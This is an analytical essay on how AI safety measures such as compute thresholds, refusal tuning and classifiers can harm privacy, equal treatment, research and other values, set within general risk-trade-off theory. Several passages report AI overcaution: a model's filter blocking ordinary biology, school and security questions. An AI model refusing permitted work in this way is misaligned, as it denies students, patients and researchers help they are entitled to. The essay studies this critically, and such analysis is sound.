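# How AI safety measures such as compute thresholds and refusal tuning can harm other protected values

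## How a safety measure can harm something it was not aimed at

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a language model, Claude Fable 5, with a filter to stop people from using the model to develop biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the filter at first blocked almost all questions about biology, including ordinary ones about lab results and symptoms, and the company knew that it would.

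A safety measure's target risk is the danger it exists to reduce, in this case a biological attack. A protected value is something that, under law, ethics or public policy, people should not give up lightly, such as privacy, equal treatment or free inquiry. A side effect is the harm a measure does to a protected value unrelated to its target risk. Two kinds of AI safety measure make good test cases because they act at different points in a model's life. Legal compute thresholds place duties on the developer according to how much computation went into a model. Refusals and filters act later, on each request a user types.

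### Models, training and compute

A language model is a computer program that continues a text one small piece at a time by calculating which piece is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. A large model has many billions of weights. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors.

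The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, divides model development into stages. In pre-training, the model processes a very large amount of text for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and gains broad knowledge. Post-training then adjusts the same weights for particular purposes. Developers may show the model examples of good answers, which is called fine-tuning, or have people rate its answers and train it towards the ones that score well.

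In AI, "compute" means computing power. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. A chip that performed 10^15 (a million billion) operations a second would take about 317 years to complete 10^25 of them. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take less than twelve days.

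*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the practical reasons regulators like to use training compute. More compute predictably improves a model's general performance, so the amount used is a rough early sign of what the model will be able to do. Large training runs are hard to hide because they take thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Officials can measure and verify the number of operations. Chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, so a government can stop someone from getting them, which is much harder with data or code.

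### What a compute threshold does

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The best-known threshold is in the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 51*). Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The Commission can also classify models below the threshold this way on other grounds, and it must revise the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

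The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) defines the target risks broadly, as significant effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The duties are narrower. Developers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, attack it to find weaknesses, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft. A threshold only determines which models these duties apply to, so any gain in safety has to come from the duties.

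A compute threshold is attractive because it exempts most developers. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a handful of companies were then developing models above the European threshold. But training runs are growing. The largest probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, ten times that threshold, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*.

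### How refusals and filters work

Refusal tuning changes a model's weights during post-training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals so that it learns to decline such requests. The aim is to prevent people from misusing the model, for instance to get help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

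Most words in a harmful request are harmless in themselves, but Xue and colleagues argue that the model learns to treat some of them as cues for refusal too. Someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer program uses the same verb as someone who asks how to kill a neighbour. Refusing a harmless request like the first is called over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) uses the other common name, false refusal.

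Some requests are dual-use, meaning the answer could serve beneficial or harmful ends, and their wording doesn't show which the user intends. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a holiday show or building a bomb. Until 2025, OpenAI typically trained the models behind ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse outright. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, consider this approach especially unsuitable for biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer can be safe and a detailed one dangerous.

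A safety classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the model, that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. According to an Anthropic support page, classifiers check every request to Fable 5 for topics that include biological weapons and offensive hacking. The system can pass a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, an arrangement known as a fallback.

Every classifier makes some false positives, which block something harmless, and some false negatives, which let something dangerous through. Developers can reduce one kind of error by moving the classifier's boundary, but this increases the other. They may deliberately block a band of requests that are probably harmless, called the safety margin.

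A careful developer might make the margin wide because a disaster would be much worse than a lost answer. Let p be the probability that answering a certain request leads to a disaster of size H, and let B be the benefit of answering when it does not. Blocking is better if p × H > (1 − p) × B, which means p > B / (B + H). If the disaster is a million times as bad as the lost answer, the break-even point is about one in a million. At that point, the classifier blocks about a million harmless requests for every one that would have ended in disaster, and by this calculation the developer has done nothing wrong. Anthropic made a similar case when it accepted a high number of false positives because misuse could be catastrophic. But nobody has good measurements of p or H for biological weapons, and the calculation leaves out who loses the answers.

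Refusal tuning and classifiers both depend on the developer's control of the model, and a developer who releases the weights gives up much of that control. Anyone can download the model and train out the refusals or run it without the classifier, and nobody can recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report* also describes benefits of open weights. Researchers with little money get a model they could never have trained, speakers of minority languages can adapt it, and a clinic could run it without sending patient records to another company. A rule against releasing weights would reduce misuse, but all these people would lose those benefits.

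### The values at stake

Seven protected values come up repeatedly in connection with these measures. The measures could plausibly harm each value in at least one way, though the evidence is much better for some of these ways than for others.

- Privacy can suffer when the state looks for large training runs. One way to find them is to make cloud companies report on their customers' computing. Sastry and colleagues see real promise in governing compute, and they still list threats to personal privacy and leaks of commercial secrets among its risks.
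- Equal treatment is at risk because refusals often follow from surface features of language. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) points to recent research that traces many such errors to overgeneralisation from words and meanings, with no harmful intent behind the request. If one group uses the suspect words more often in everyday speech, its members will run into more refusals.
- Free expression narrows if developers have a model decline controversial subjects. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions this as one way of coping with users who disagree about what the right answer is.
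- Access to knowledge is what a student loses when a filter blocks a school question. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected complaints of this kind from social media. Screenshots prove that such blocks occur and say little about how often.
- Research is exposed because scientists who fight a disease may have to handle its cause. To make a live vaccine they grow the pathogen itself, so their questions can look like an attacker's.
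- Competition weakens if only rich companies can afford to comply. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief, raises this worry about licences for AI developers. A high compute threshold pulls the other way, since it exempts those who train smaller models.
- Security itself can lose out, since defenders have to study attacks. Anthropic's support page tells people who use Fable 5 for routine cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates.

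### Failure, expense and side effects

Objections to AI safety rules often treat three different complaints as one: that a rule does not work, that it costs too much, and that it damages something else worth protecting. Each complaint needs different evidence and a different remedy.

A safety measure can fail to reduce the danger it targets. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) discuss restricting large open models to defend against biological weapons. If an attacker can get the same help from a smaller model or a proprietary one, the restriction may leave the danger about the same. They call this regulatory mismatch, or vertical misalignment. As evidence, they showed that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers as the chatbots in a widely reported 2023 study. That comparison is now badly out of date. By August 2026, Anthropic's own assessments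 indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable anywhere else. Because the evidence can change this much, any judgment about whether a measure works needs to be dated.

Testing a model takes staff, chips and time, and Guha and colleagues sum up the tension in auditing as "effective but expensive". Society pays for many useful precautions, so a large bill alone is only a reason to compare it with the benefit. The expense becomes a side effect if it drives small firms out of the market, because competition is itself a protected value.

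The last complaint is about conflict between values, which Guha and colleagues call horizontal misalignment. It can arise even when everyone obeys a rule and the rule works as intended. In their best example, the US Privacy Act of 1974 limits the personal data that federal agencies collect. A later executive order on racial justice required the agencies to assess disparities between groups, which takes the same kind of data, and 21 of 25 agencies reported data problems that hindered this work. The Act's protection of privacy had made it harder to pursue racial justice, and money was not the main obstacle.

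Sastry and colleagues make a similar distinction for compute. They classify the concentration of power and threats to privacy as unintended consequences, and evasion and better algorithms, which can make a threshold useless, as problems of feasibility and efficacy.

The term side effect covers only harm to another protected value. One way to isolate it is to ask what people would still lose if a measure prevented its target risk completely and cost nothing to run. In the biology case, a patient with a puzzling lab result would still get a weaker model's answer instead of a stronger one's. Better engineering can remove the part of that loss that comes from an imprecise filter, and Anthropic has since removed much of it. Some loss would remain however good the engineering, because a virologist and a terrorist can send the same sentence.

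A measure that harms protected values may still be worth having, because the risk it targets also threatens such values, above all human life. Governments therefore face what the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may adopt useless or even harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to the risk.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

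Researchers approach these side effects in several ways.

- Theory identifies the ways in which reducing one risk can create or increase another, a situation known as a risk trade-off, but it cannot establish that any of them has happened.
- Formal models in law and economics show what follows from stated assumptions, and are as good as those assumptions.
- Experiments change one thing about a model's training and hold the rest fixed, so they can show cause and effect, at least for the models in the experiment.
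- Tests on real requests show which people and which kinds of work a model wrongly turns away.
- Observation of a deployed system shows what its users actually met, although the developer usually holds most of the data.
- Counts and simulations estimate how many models or companies a threshold catches today, and how many it would catch if compute kept growing at an assumed rate.
- Case reports prove that a certain harm is possible and show how it came about, without saying how common it is.
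- Surveys and user studies record which trade-offs people say they would accept, and sometimes how they react to a refusal.

A model that refused every request would look perfectly safe on a test of harmful ones, so studies of refusals have to measure both how often models comply with harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* measures both across several sets of test questions.

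## Theory of risk trade-offs and policy coherence

Most of the theory of side effects comes from sociology, economics and the study of health and environmental rules. In an early landmark essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton named five reasons why deliberate actions so often have consequences that people did not expect.

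- Ignorance: people rarely know enough to predict the results of what they do, and they seldom have time to find out before they must act.
- Error: they misread the situation, or assume that what worked last time will work again.
- The "imperious immediacy of interest": someone wants the immediate result so badly that they don't consider what else will follow.
- Basic values: some people act because their principles demand it, whatever happens next. In Merton's example, the Protestant ethic of hard work and thrift made believers rich, and their wealth then wore away the austerity.
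- Self-defeating prediction: a public forecast changes what people do. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer as wealth became concentrated. The forecast helped to inspire workers to organise, and their unions slowed the trend.

More research helps with ignorance and some kinds of error, but it does little when an official could have investigated and preferred not to. Merton also warned readers not to confuse unforeseen results with bad ones, since unforeseen results can be beneficial. A harm can also be a side effect even when it is foreseen, as when a surgeon knows in advance that the wound will hurt.

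### Four types of risk trade-off

Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, supplied much of the vocabulary that scholars of regulation now use. In their terms, a countervailing risk is a danger that arises from an attempt to reduce another risk, the target risk. They sort countervailing risks by whether the harm is of the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

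| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Same people | Risk offset | Risk substitution |
| Different people | Risk transfer | Risk transformation |

A vaccine that gives a few recipients the disease it protects against produces a risk offset. Rascoff and Revesz (2002) retell several cases of the other types from American regulation in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*. Requiring children's pyjamas to be treated with the flame retardant Tris protected children from fire but raised their risk of certain cancers, which is risk substitution. Recycling lead batteries can transfer the risk of lead poisoning to smelter workers and people living nearby. Fuel economy standards cut pollution but also encouraged people to buy smaller cars, which protect their occupants less well in a crash. This is a risk transformation because it replaces a harm to people who breathe exhaust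 with a different harm to people who ride in cars. Rascoff and Revesz admit that these are largely the same people, so the label depends partly on how the analyst defines the groups.

When a measure moves harm to different people, a fall in total deaths doesn't settle whether the measure is fair. If the new harm is of a different kind from the one the measure reduces, it is often another agency's responsibility, and the regulator may never look at it.

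Graham and Wiener give three main reasons why regulators overlook countervailing risks, and Esty finds them convincing in *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996), a review of their book. The people who will bear the new risk may have no say in the decision. Officials, like everyone else, pay more attention to recent and visible disasters than to slow harms. And legislators give each agency a narrow job. An agency can therefore neglect a harm even when nobody in it is careless, which makes Merton's "immediacy of interest" a feature of organisations here.

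Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, looks for evidence of this in medicine, where "iatrogenic" means caused by treatment. Researchers at Harvard examined more than 30,000 hospital records from New York State and found that care had injured the patient in 3.7% of hospital stays. Of these injuries, 72.3% did not result from doctors' errors. Wiener mainly blames the division of care among people who fail to share information, and suspects that government agencies have the same problem. The 72.3% figure is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, since some drugs would cause side effects even in a perfectly coordinated hospital.

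### Calculating the net effect

Let ΔTR be the amount by which a measure reduces the target risk, and ΔCR the amount by which it increases countervailing risks. Wiener's rule is to choose the measure with the largest value of

ΔTR − ΔCR.

Suppose one measure prevents 10 deaths and causes none, another prevents 100 and causes 20, and a third prevents 110 and causes 60. A regulator who must do no harm has to choose the first, which saves 10 people, while one who ignores side effects will choose the third, for a net saving of 50. The second is the best choice because it saves 80 on net. Requiring a measure to do "more good than harm" doesn't identify the best one, since all three meet that requirement.

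Subtracting one harm from another requires a common unit. Even deaths are hard to compare, because people don't regard them all as equal. In research that Wiener cites, people preferred death from a sudden injury to death from cancer by a factor of about two, so an analyst who respects that preference would count each cancer death about double. There is no agreed weight for a loss of privacy or free inquiry, and psychologists have found values that people refuse to trade at all. Wiener replies that officials have to choose anyway, and that if they decline to compare the harms, they are only comparing them arbitrarily. That is a good reason to compare the harms openly, but it doesn't supply the missing weights, and Esty accepts that some of these choices will always be political.

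Analysis also takes time and resources, and no one can trace every consequence of a rule. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, suggests weighing how much studying one more side effect could improve the decision against the resources and delay the study would involve.

A safety measure can do more good than harm and still involve an avoidable trade-off. According to US government figures from 1997, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Weaker airbags would have killed fewer children but also saved fewer adults. Graham and Wiener call the best combinations of risks available at a given time the "risk protection frontier", and weakening the airbag only moves from one point on it to another. They call a change that reduces both risks a "risk-superior move". For airbags, this meant putting children in the back seat and designing airbags that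 adjust to the person in front of them.

Medicine has made many such moves. In one hospital that the surgeon Joseph Lister studied in the 1860s, 45% of amputation patients died of infection before surgeons began using antiseptics and 15% afterwards. Surgeons had resisted the idea that their own incisions were doing harm, and in England they did so for about twenty years.

### Child seats on aeroplanes

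In 2003 the US Federal Aviation Administration was planning to require children under two to travel in their own safety seats instead of on a parent's lap. The seats were safer, but parents would probably have to buy another ticket, and some might drive instead, which is more dangerous for most of these trips. In *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003) calculated how many families could switch to driving before the rule caused more deaths than it prevented.

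Requiring safety seats for children under two on US commercial flights would save about 0.4 lives a year, or one child every two and a half years. These children boarded flights about 6.5 million times a year. At the average passenger's risk of 27.7 deaths per 100 million boardings, that comes to 1.8 deaths a year. A safety seat might help only in crashes that someone survived, which accounted for about 30% of deaths, or 0.54 a year. Newman and colleagues assumed that a restrained child has half the average passenger's risk in such a crash, and that a child on a lap has 2.5 times the risk of a restrained child. The expected number of deaths a year is therefore 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.27 with safety seats and 0.27 × 2.5 = 0.675 without them, a difference of 0.405.

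Newman and colleagues also estimated the road deaths. They assumed that a family that drove instead of flying would drive an extra 300 miles for each boarding it gave up. American roads had 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles. They multiplied this rate by 1.5, because a family car carries more people than the average car, and then by about 0.3, because parents with a baby are mostly sober, around thirty and driving on safer kinds of road. If every family switched to driving, the extra miles would cause about 12.9 deaths a year, while the same families, with three people in each, would avoid about 5.4 deaths in the air, for a net loss of 7.5 lives.

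If only a share s of families switches, the loss is 7.5 × s. The rule breaks even when this equals the lives that the seats save:

s × (12.9 − 5.4) = 0.405, so s = 0.405 / 7.5 = 5.4%.

Above that share, the rule causes more deaths than it prevents. The threshold rises to about 13% if the average extra drive is 200 miles, and falls to about 1% if these parents are no safer on the road than other drivers. Newman and colleagues thought the threshold was unlikely to exceed 15%.

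They didn't estimate how many families would really switch to driving. The FAA had used an economic model to do so in a 1995 report to Congress, and its estimate was about 20%. Put into the calculation above, that rate gives roughly one extra death a year. The FAA's figure was 8.2, largely because it assumed that parents drive less safely. The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) again found a net loss, of 72 lives over ten years. The analyses agree that the rule would probably increase deaths, but their estimates of how many differ, and whether it would increase deaths at all depends on a switching rate that came from a model. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, thought the FAA had set that rate too high.

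The calculation may also leave out some benefits. When NTSB staff analyzed the FAA's argument, they expected a rule for airlines to influence private flying too. Private flying accidents killed 622 people in 2003, but the staff had no complete count of the infants who travel that way. Newman and colleagues leave out injuries from turbulence, which safety seats might prevent.

In Graham and Wiener's terms, this looks like a risk transfer. The children the rule saves belong to families that keep flying, and the people it kills belong to families that can't or won't pay for another seat. An analyst who treats all families with babies as one population would call it an offset and miss that the harm falls on those more sensitive to the fare.

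The cost of the rule is a separate objection. Newman and colleagues estimated that, at $200 a ticket, the rule would cost about $1.3 billion for each life saved, even if no family drove instead. A society could decide to pay that much, but it could hardly ignore the road deaths.

Yet those deaths are almost impossible to see. In *Hearts and Minds and Child Restraints in Airplanes*, Bishai (2003) points out that nobody at the scene of a car crash can tell that the parents were $100 away from deciding to fly. When a baby dies on a parent's lap in a plane crash, investigators have a name and a photograph. Bishai considers the public's wish to save the identifiable child part of being human, but he wants people to remember the children killed in car crashes as well. More generally, people can often see when a safety measure has failed, but the harm it causes elsewhere may show up only in a statistical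 comparison.

### Policy coherence

The child-seat calculation traces the effects of one rule. Research on policy coherence examines how well governments' many goals and rules fit together. *Understanding Policy Coherence* (Nilsson et al., 2012) treats coherence as a property of policies that reduces conflicts and promotes synergies between policies, so that governments can reach agreed goals. Its method is to list the objectives in each policy area, use a matrix to identify which pairs interact, and then study the most important pairs closely.

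Policy coherence analysis separates a policy's objectives from its instruments and from how officials implement them, which helps show where a conflict arises. The US Privacy Act's conflict with racial justice arose from its instruments, which a government can change more easily than its objectives. Few people would call privacy and racial justice incompatible goals.

In *Map the Interactions between Sustainable Development Goals* (2016), Nilsson, Dave Griggs and Martin Visbeck proposed a scale from −3 to +3 to describe how progress on one goal affects another.

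| Score | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | Indivisible | Ending discrimination against women is inseparable from their full participation in public life |
| +2 | Reinforcing | Access to electricity powers pumps for irrigation |
| +1 | Enabling | Electric light in rural homes lets children do homework at night |
| 0 | Consistent | Education for all has no significant effect on ocean conservation |
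| −1 | Constraining | Action on climate change limits the choice of energy sources |
| −2 | Counteracting | Higher consumption for the sake of growth works against waste reduction |
| −3 | Cancelling | Full protection of a nature reserve rules out public recreation there |

The scores only show order, so a −2 and a +2 don't add up to zero, because the harm and the benefit may not be equal in size. The score also depends on the direction of the interaction. Electric light helps children do their homework, for example, but their homework has very little effect on the electricity grid. Nilsson, Griggs and Visbeck also ask users to consider whether an interaction is reversible and how certain it is, and they stress that the score can change with place, technology and government. For example, the child-seat rule might score −2 against road safety if families pay for the extra ticket and 0 if they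 don't.

Unlike Wiener's subtraction, the scale needs no common unit, so analysts can apply it to privacy or equal treatment as readily as to deaths. A table of scores shows where goals conflict and roughly how badly, but it doesn't settle whether a government should go ahead with a measure. Someone still has to decide which goal should take priority.

### Tinbergen's rule

Sometimes two goals conflict only because policymakers have too few tools to meet both. The economist Jan Tinbergen showed in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952) that to hit several independent targets exactly, a government needs at least as many independent instruments.

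The algebra is short. Suppose a government has one instrument, set at level x, and it affects two outcomes:

y₁ = a·x and y₂ = b·x.

To bring y₁ to its target, the government must set x to that target divided by a. This fixes y₂ too, at whatever value b·x happens to be, and only luck would make it the right one. Now add a second instrument, z:

y₁ = a·x + c·z and y₂ = b·x + d·z.

With two equations and two unknowns, the government can reach any pair of targets as long as ad − bc is not zero. If it is zero, the two instruments move the outcomes in the same proportions, so they act as a single instrument.

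A rule that every baby must have a paid seat is a single policy instrument that affects both deaths in the air and deaths on the road. The price parents pay is a second instrument. Newman and colleagues describe an option that the FAA had modelled and found far better than the requirement. Parents could reserve the seat next to them for the baby for free, as long as the airline didn't sell it. On flights with empty seats, most of the safety benefit would remain, and families would have no new reason to drive. Bishai favours much the same compromise.

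Tinbergen's rule applies when a government wants to hit its targets exactly. A government that accepts falling slightly short of each target can use fewer instruments. Having enough instruments does not guarantee success either, since each has limits and may have side effects. Wiener describes a cascade of side effects in medicine, where surgery leads to infection, doctors treat the infection with antibiotics, and the antibiotics breed resistant bacteria. He expects a similar cascade when each unwelcome effect of a law leads to another law and another agency.

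### Do analysts look only for harms?

Rascoff and Revesz accept that regulations have side effects. Their complaint is that people who study risk trade-offs look only for the bad ones. Limits on carbon monoxide from cars, which the US government introduced to clean the air, also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and from suicide by exhaust fumes. An analyst who searches only for countervailing risks will miss such benefits and may reject a rule that deserves adoption. Rascoff and Revesz want agencies to treat hidden benefits and hidden harms alike. If ΔAB stands for these ancillary benefits, the quantity to maximise becomes

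ΔTR + ΔAB − ΔCR.

They trace the bias to the campaigns for deregulation that followed the US elections of 1980 and 1994, when the method spread. Opponents of regulation found it useful because some laws barred agencies from considering monetary costs but not from weighing one health risk against another. In 1992 the White House budget office suspended its review of proposed limits on more than 600 workplace air contaminants, arguing that the cost of compliance could reduce workers' incomes and so make them less healthy. Senator Edward Kennedy called this "Alice in Wonderland economics", and the office soon backed down.

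Wiener would exclude that argument from the analysis of countervailing risks. He compares it to triage, in which a hospital that spends its resources on one patient has less for the others. A countervailing risk, by contrast, is like a drug's side effect, which would occur even if the drug were free and unlimited. Rascoff and Revesz are not persuaded by the distinction and group the two together, since in both cases a rule meant to protect health ends up damaging it. Wiener's distinction is more useful for separating a measure's expense from its side effects, although the child-seat case is hard to classify because the road deaths are a side effect caused by the price of the ticket.

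Graham and Wiener argued that hidden benefits would be less common than hidden harms. They wrote that well-organised groups press regulators to move risks onto people who aren't taking part in the discussion, and that no comparable force produces accidental benefits. Rascoff and Revesz answer that this could explain only transfers and transformations, where the harm moves to other people. They add that regulators usually hear from several rival groups, and that a lobby has good reason to propose rules with wider benefits because the beneficiaries become allies. Both sides are reasoning from incentives, and only a count across many rules could show which effect is more common.

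In 2020 Wiener replied that *Risk vs. Risk* had already called for a full analysis of both harms and benefits. Rascoff and Revesz had conceded that Graham and Wiener were the only advocates of the method to consider hidden benefits. Wiener also notes that US government guidance has explicitly required agencies to assess ancillary impacts since 2003. The criticism is therefore stronger against the way officials and judges used the method than against the theory, which can easily include hidden benefits. It still applies to anyone who lists only the harms of a safety measure.

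### A stock argument against reform

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman found that over two centuries, opponents of the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state kept making the same three arguments. The perversity thesis is that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. The futility thesis is that it will change nothing. The jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger something valuable that society has already achieved.

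Anyone who warns that a safety measure will damage privacy or free inquiry is making what Hirschman called a jeopardy argument. People can make such arguments against any proposal, without evidence, and still sound wise. His history of such arguments is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it can't show that a particular warning is false, and he did not deny that reforms sometimes backfire. He also found that reformers have stock arguments of their own, including the assumption that new and old reforms will always support each other. An analyst who fills a coherence matrix with positive scores may be making that mistake.

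Environmentalists had the same suspicion of risk analysis in the 1990s. Esty, a former official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), thought they had cause, because some bills in Congress would have overloaded the agency with paperwork. He still urged them to fight for better analysis, since without any, public fear and lobbying would decide which risks the government tackled. Wiener adds that conservatives and liberals both worry about side effects, with conservatives citing environmental rules and liberals citing dams, harsh prison sentences and police chases. In California in 1994, 8,074 police chases led to 39 deaths, including those of 12 innocent bystanders. Wiener doesn't vouch for every example he lists, and expects some such claims to be exaggerated.

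One way to test a suspicious argument is to measure the effect it predicts. Ground-level ozone damages people's lungs, but it also blocks some of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. When the EPA tightened its ozone standard, opponents sued, arguing that the agency had ignored this protection. This was a typical jeopardy argument, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ordered the EPA to consider it. In 2001 the EPA announced that the extra harm from ultraviolet light was negligible compared with the health benefits of cleaner air. Two economists, one of whom had written studies that the opponents relied on, objected that the agency had not given the scientific evidence enough weight.

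## Legal and economic models of conflict between AI rules and other goals

Scholars developed the theory of risk trade-offs by studying rules for cars, aircraft and air pollution. Lawyers and economists have since modelled how AI rules could create similar trade-offs. The lawyers trace which goals a rule would bring into conflict, and the economists work out how profit-seeking companies would respond to it.

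### Vertical and horizontal misalignment

Guha and colleagues treat regulation as a chain that starts with something people value, such as safety from epidemics. Officials turn that value into an objective they can enforce, such as a limit on the release of large models, and companies change their behaviour to comply. Vertical misalignment is a mismatch between the value, objective and behaviour in one chain, and horizontal misalignment is a conflict between chains that start from different values.

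Chemical weapons provide an example of a vertical mismatch. Guha and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules. In less than six hours on an in-house server, the model generated 40,000 candidates that met the researchers' threshold, including the nerve agent VX. These were only designs for compounds that someone would still have to make. But a rule for large language models would not have covered this model, which was smaller and of a different kind.

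Officials can often fix a vertical mismatch by choosing a better target. For biological weapons, Guha and colleagues suggest that controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials may work better than controls on models. A better target doesn't remove a horizontal conflict. Horizontal conflicts resemble the countervailing risks that Graham and Wiener classified, but they also cover values, such as privacy, that are hard to express as risks.

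### Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing

Guha and colleagues apply this framework to the four kinds of rule that dominated American proposals when they wrote in 2024.

Disclosure rules make companies publish information about their systems or label what the systems produce. One popular proposal is to require a watermark, a hidden signal that marks a text as AI-written, but experts dispute whether watermarks work reliably in text. The alternative is a detector that guesses from the writing itself, but Guha and colleagues point to evidence that such detectors are inaccurate and biased against people who aren't native speakers of English. A university that used one to enforce a labelling rule would gain some openness about AI but treat its foreign students unfairly. Requiring every AI system to explain its decisions may also make some systems less accurate, given current methods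 of producing explanations, so a patient might get an explanation along with a slightly worse diagnosis.

Registration puts models on an official list so that the government knows which models exist. Guha and colleagues warn that it may also undermine independent evaluation. Some proposals, for example, would penalize the use of unregistered models, which could deter outside researchers from downloading such models to look for faults.

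A licensing scheme bars anyone from operating a model without permission. The regulator has to set standards for a general model without knowing what people will use it for, and the cost of meeting them may protect companies that are already large. A hypothetical licence that cost $5 million to obtain would equal 0.05% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion and 50% for one with sales of $10 million, though a regulator could charge small developers less. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was among those calling for licences in 2023, which is consistent with the worry about incumbents but doesn't reveal a motive.

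A policy can improve safety by reducing competition. In 2026, the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy described a working paper that models the race to build artificial general intelligence. In that model, the best policy can be to limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so that they have room to work on safety as well as capability. According to the paper, a government-backed project that puts safety ahead of speed could also help, because it could make private rivals more cautious without removing any of them.

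Auditing raises the fewest conflicts between values but the most practical problems. No American agency was well placed to audit AI systems when Guha and colleagues wrote, and a government that relies on outside auditors has to trust that they are independent and accurate.

### The conflict between privacy and measuring bias

The clearest horizontal conflict that Guha and colleagues describe is between privacy and the measurement of bias. Suppose an agency uses an AI system to decide on applications for a benefit, and it approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another. Under the 80% rule, a common American test for hiring, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. Here the ratio is 40/60, or 67%, so the agency should investigate. Without the column that records each applicant's group, the agency knows only that it approved 100 of 200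 applicants. That total is equally consistent with 50 approvals from each group or 100 from one and none from the other, so no statistical method can recover the difference between the groups from it.

The US Privacy Act lets an agency keep only the personal information that is relevant and necessary to its task, and an agency can usually pay a benefit without knowing the recipient's race. This limit has a good reason, since a government that has no list of people's race can't misuse one. When 25 agencies assessed racial disparities, 21 reported problems with their data. Privacy law may not explain all of these problems, because records can also be old or incomplete.

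An AI system can discriminate by race even when its data omits race, because it can infer race from other information that correlates with it. *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (Herbosch, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists reported that it was biased against Black defendants, although ethnicity was not among its inputs. An agency that collects no data on race will also have a harder time finding out whether it discriminates.

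A partial solution, called differential privacy, is to collect the data and add random noise to the published statistics, so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in them. If the noise typically changes a count by five, it moves the approval rate by 0.05 percentage points in a group of 10,000 people but by 25 points in a group of 20, which could hide a serious disparity or create a false one. Guha and colleagues cite research on how this noise affects the study of health disparities. Members of the smallest minorities benefit most from the noise because they are the easiest to identify, but they also lose the most information about how the agency treats them.

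### How a safety standard can make a product less safe

For many AI products, one company makes a general model and a second, specialist company adapts it for a particular purpose, such as summarising doctors' notes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study how a safety rule for one of these companies may change what the other does.

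The game has four steps.

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the maker, the specialist or both.
2. The maker decides how much to invest in the general model's performance and safety.
3. The specialist adapts the model and can raise its performance and safety further.
4. The product goes on sale, and the companies share the revenue, which rises with both qualities.

Either company can pull out, in which case neither earns anything. Each wants only profit and can predict how the other will respond.

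The simplest version ignores performance. Let g be the level of safety at which the maker hands over the model, and s the level in the finished product. Suppose that revenue equals s, that the companies split it equally, and that costs rise with the square of the improvement, so each further step is more expensive than the last. The profits are then

maker: s/2 − g²

specialist: s/2 − (s − g)².

Without regulation, the specialist adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which happens at s = g + 0.25. Knowing this, the maker earns the most by choosing g = 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

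Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to bring the finished product to a safety level of at least 0.4, which the product already exceeds. The rule makes the product less safe, even though both companies obey it, because the maker can now profit by investing nothing in safety. Without the rule, the specialist would have responded by stopping at 0.25, and the maker would have earned only 0.125, less than it did by investing. With the rule, the specialist has to reach 0.4, and it does so because a profit of 0.04 is better than nothing. The maker then earns 0.2, which is more than it earned before the rule.

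The 0.4 standard is an illustration using Laufer and colleagues' formulas. In their own example, where the companies can renegotiate how they split the revenue, a standard of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49. They call a standard weak if it is no higher than the safety level the companies would have reached without it, and they show that a stronger standard cannot backfire. In the illustration, a standard below 0.375 has no effect because the maker would earn less by relying on it.

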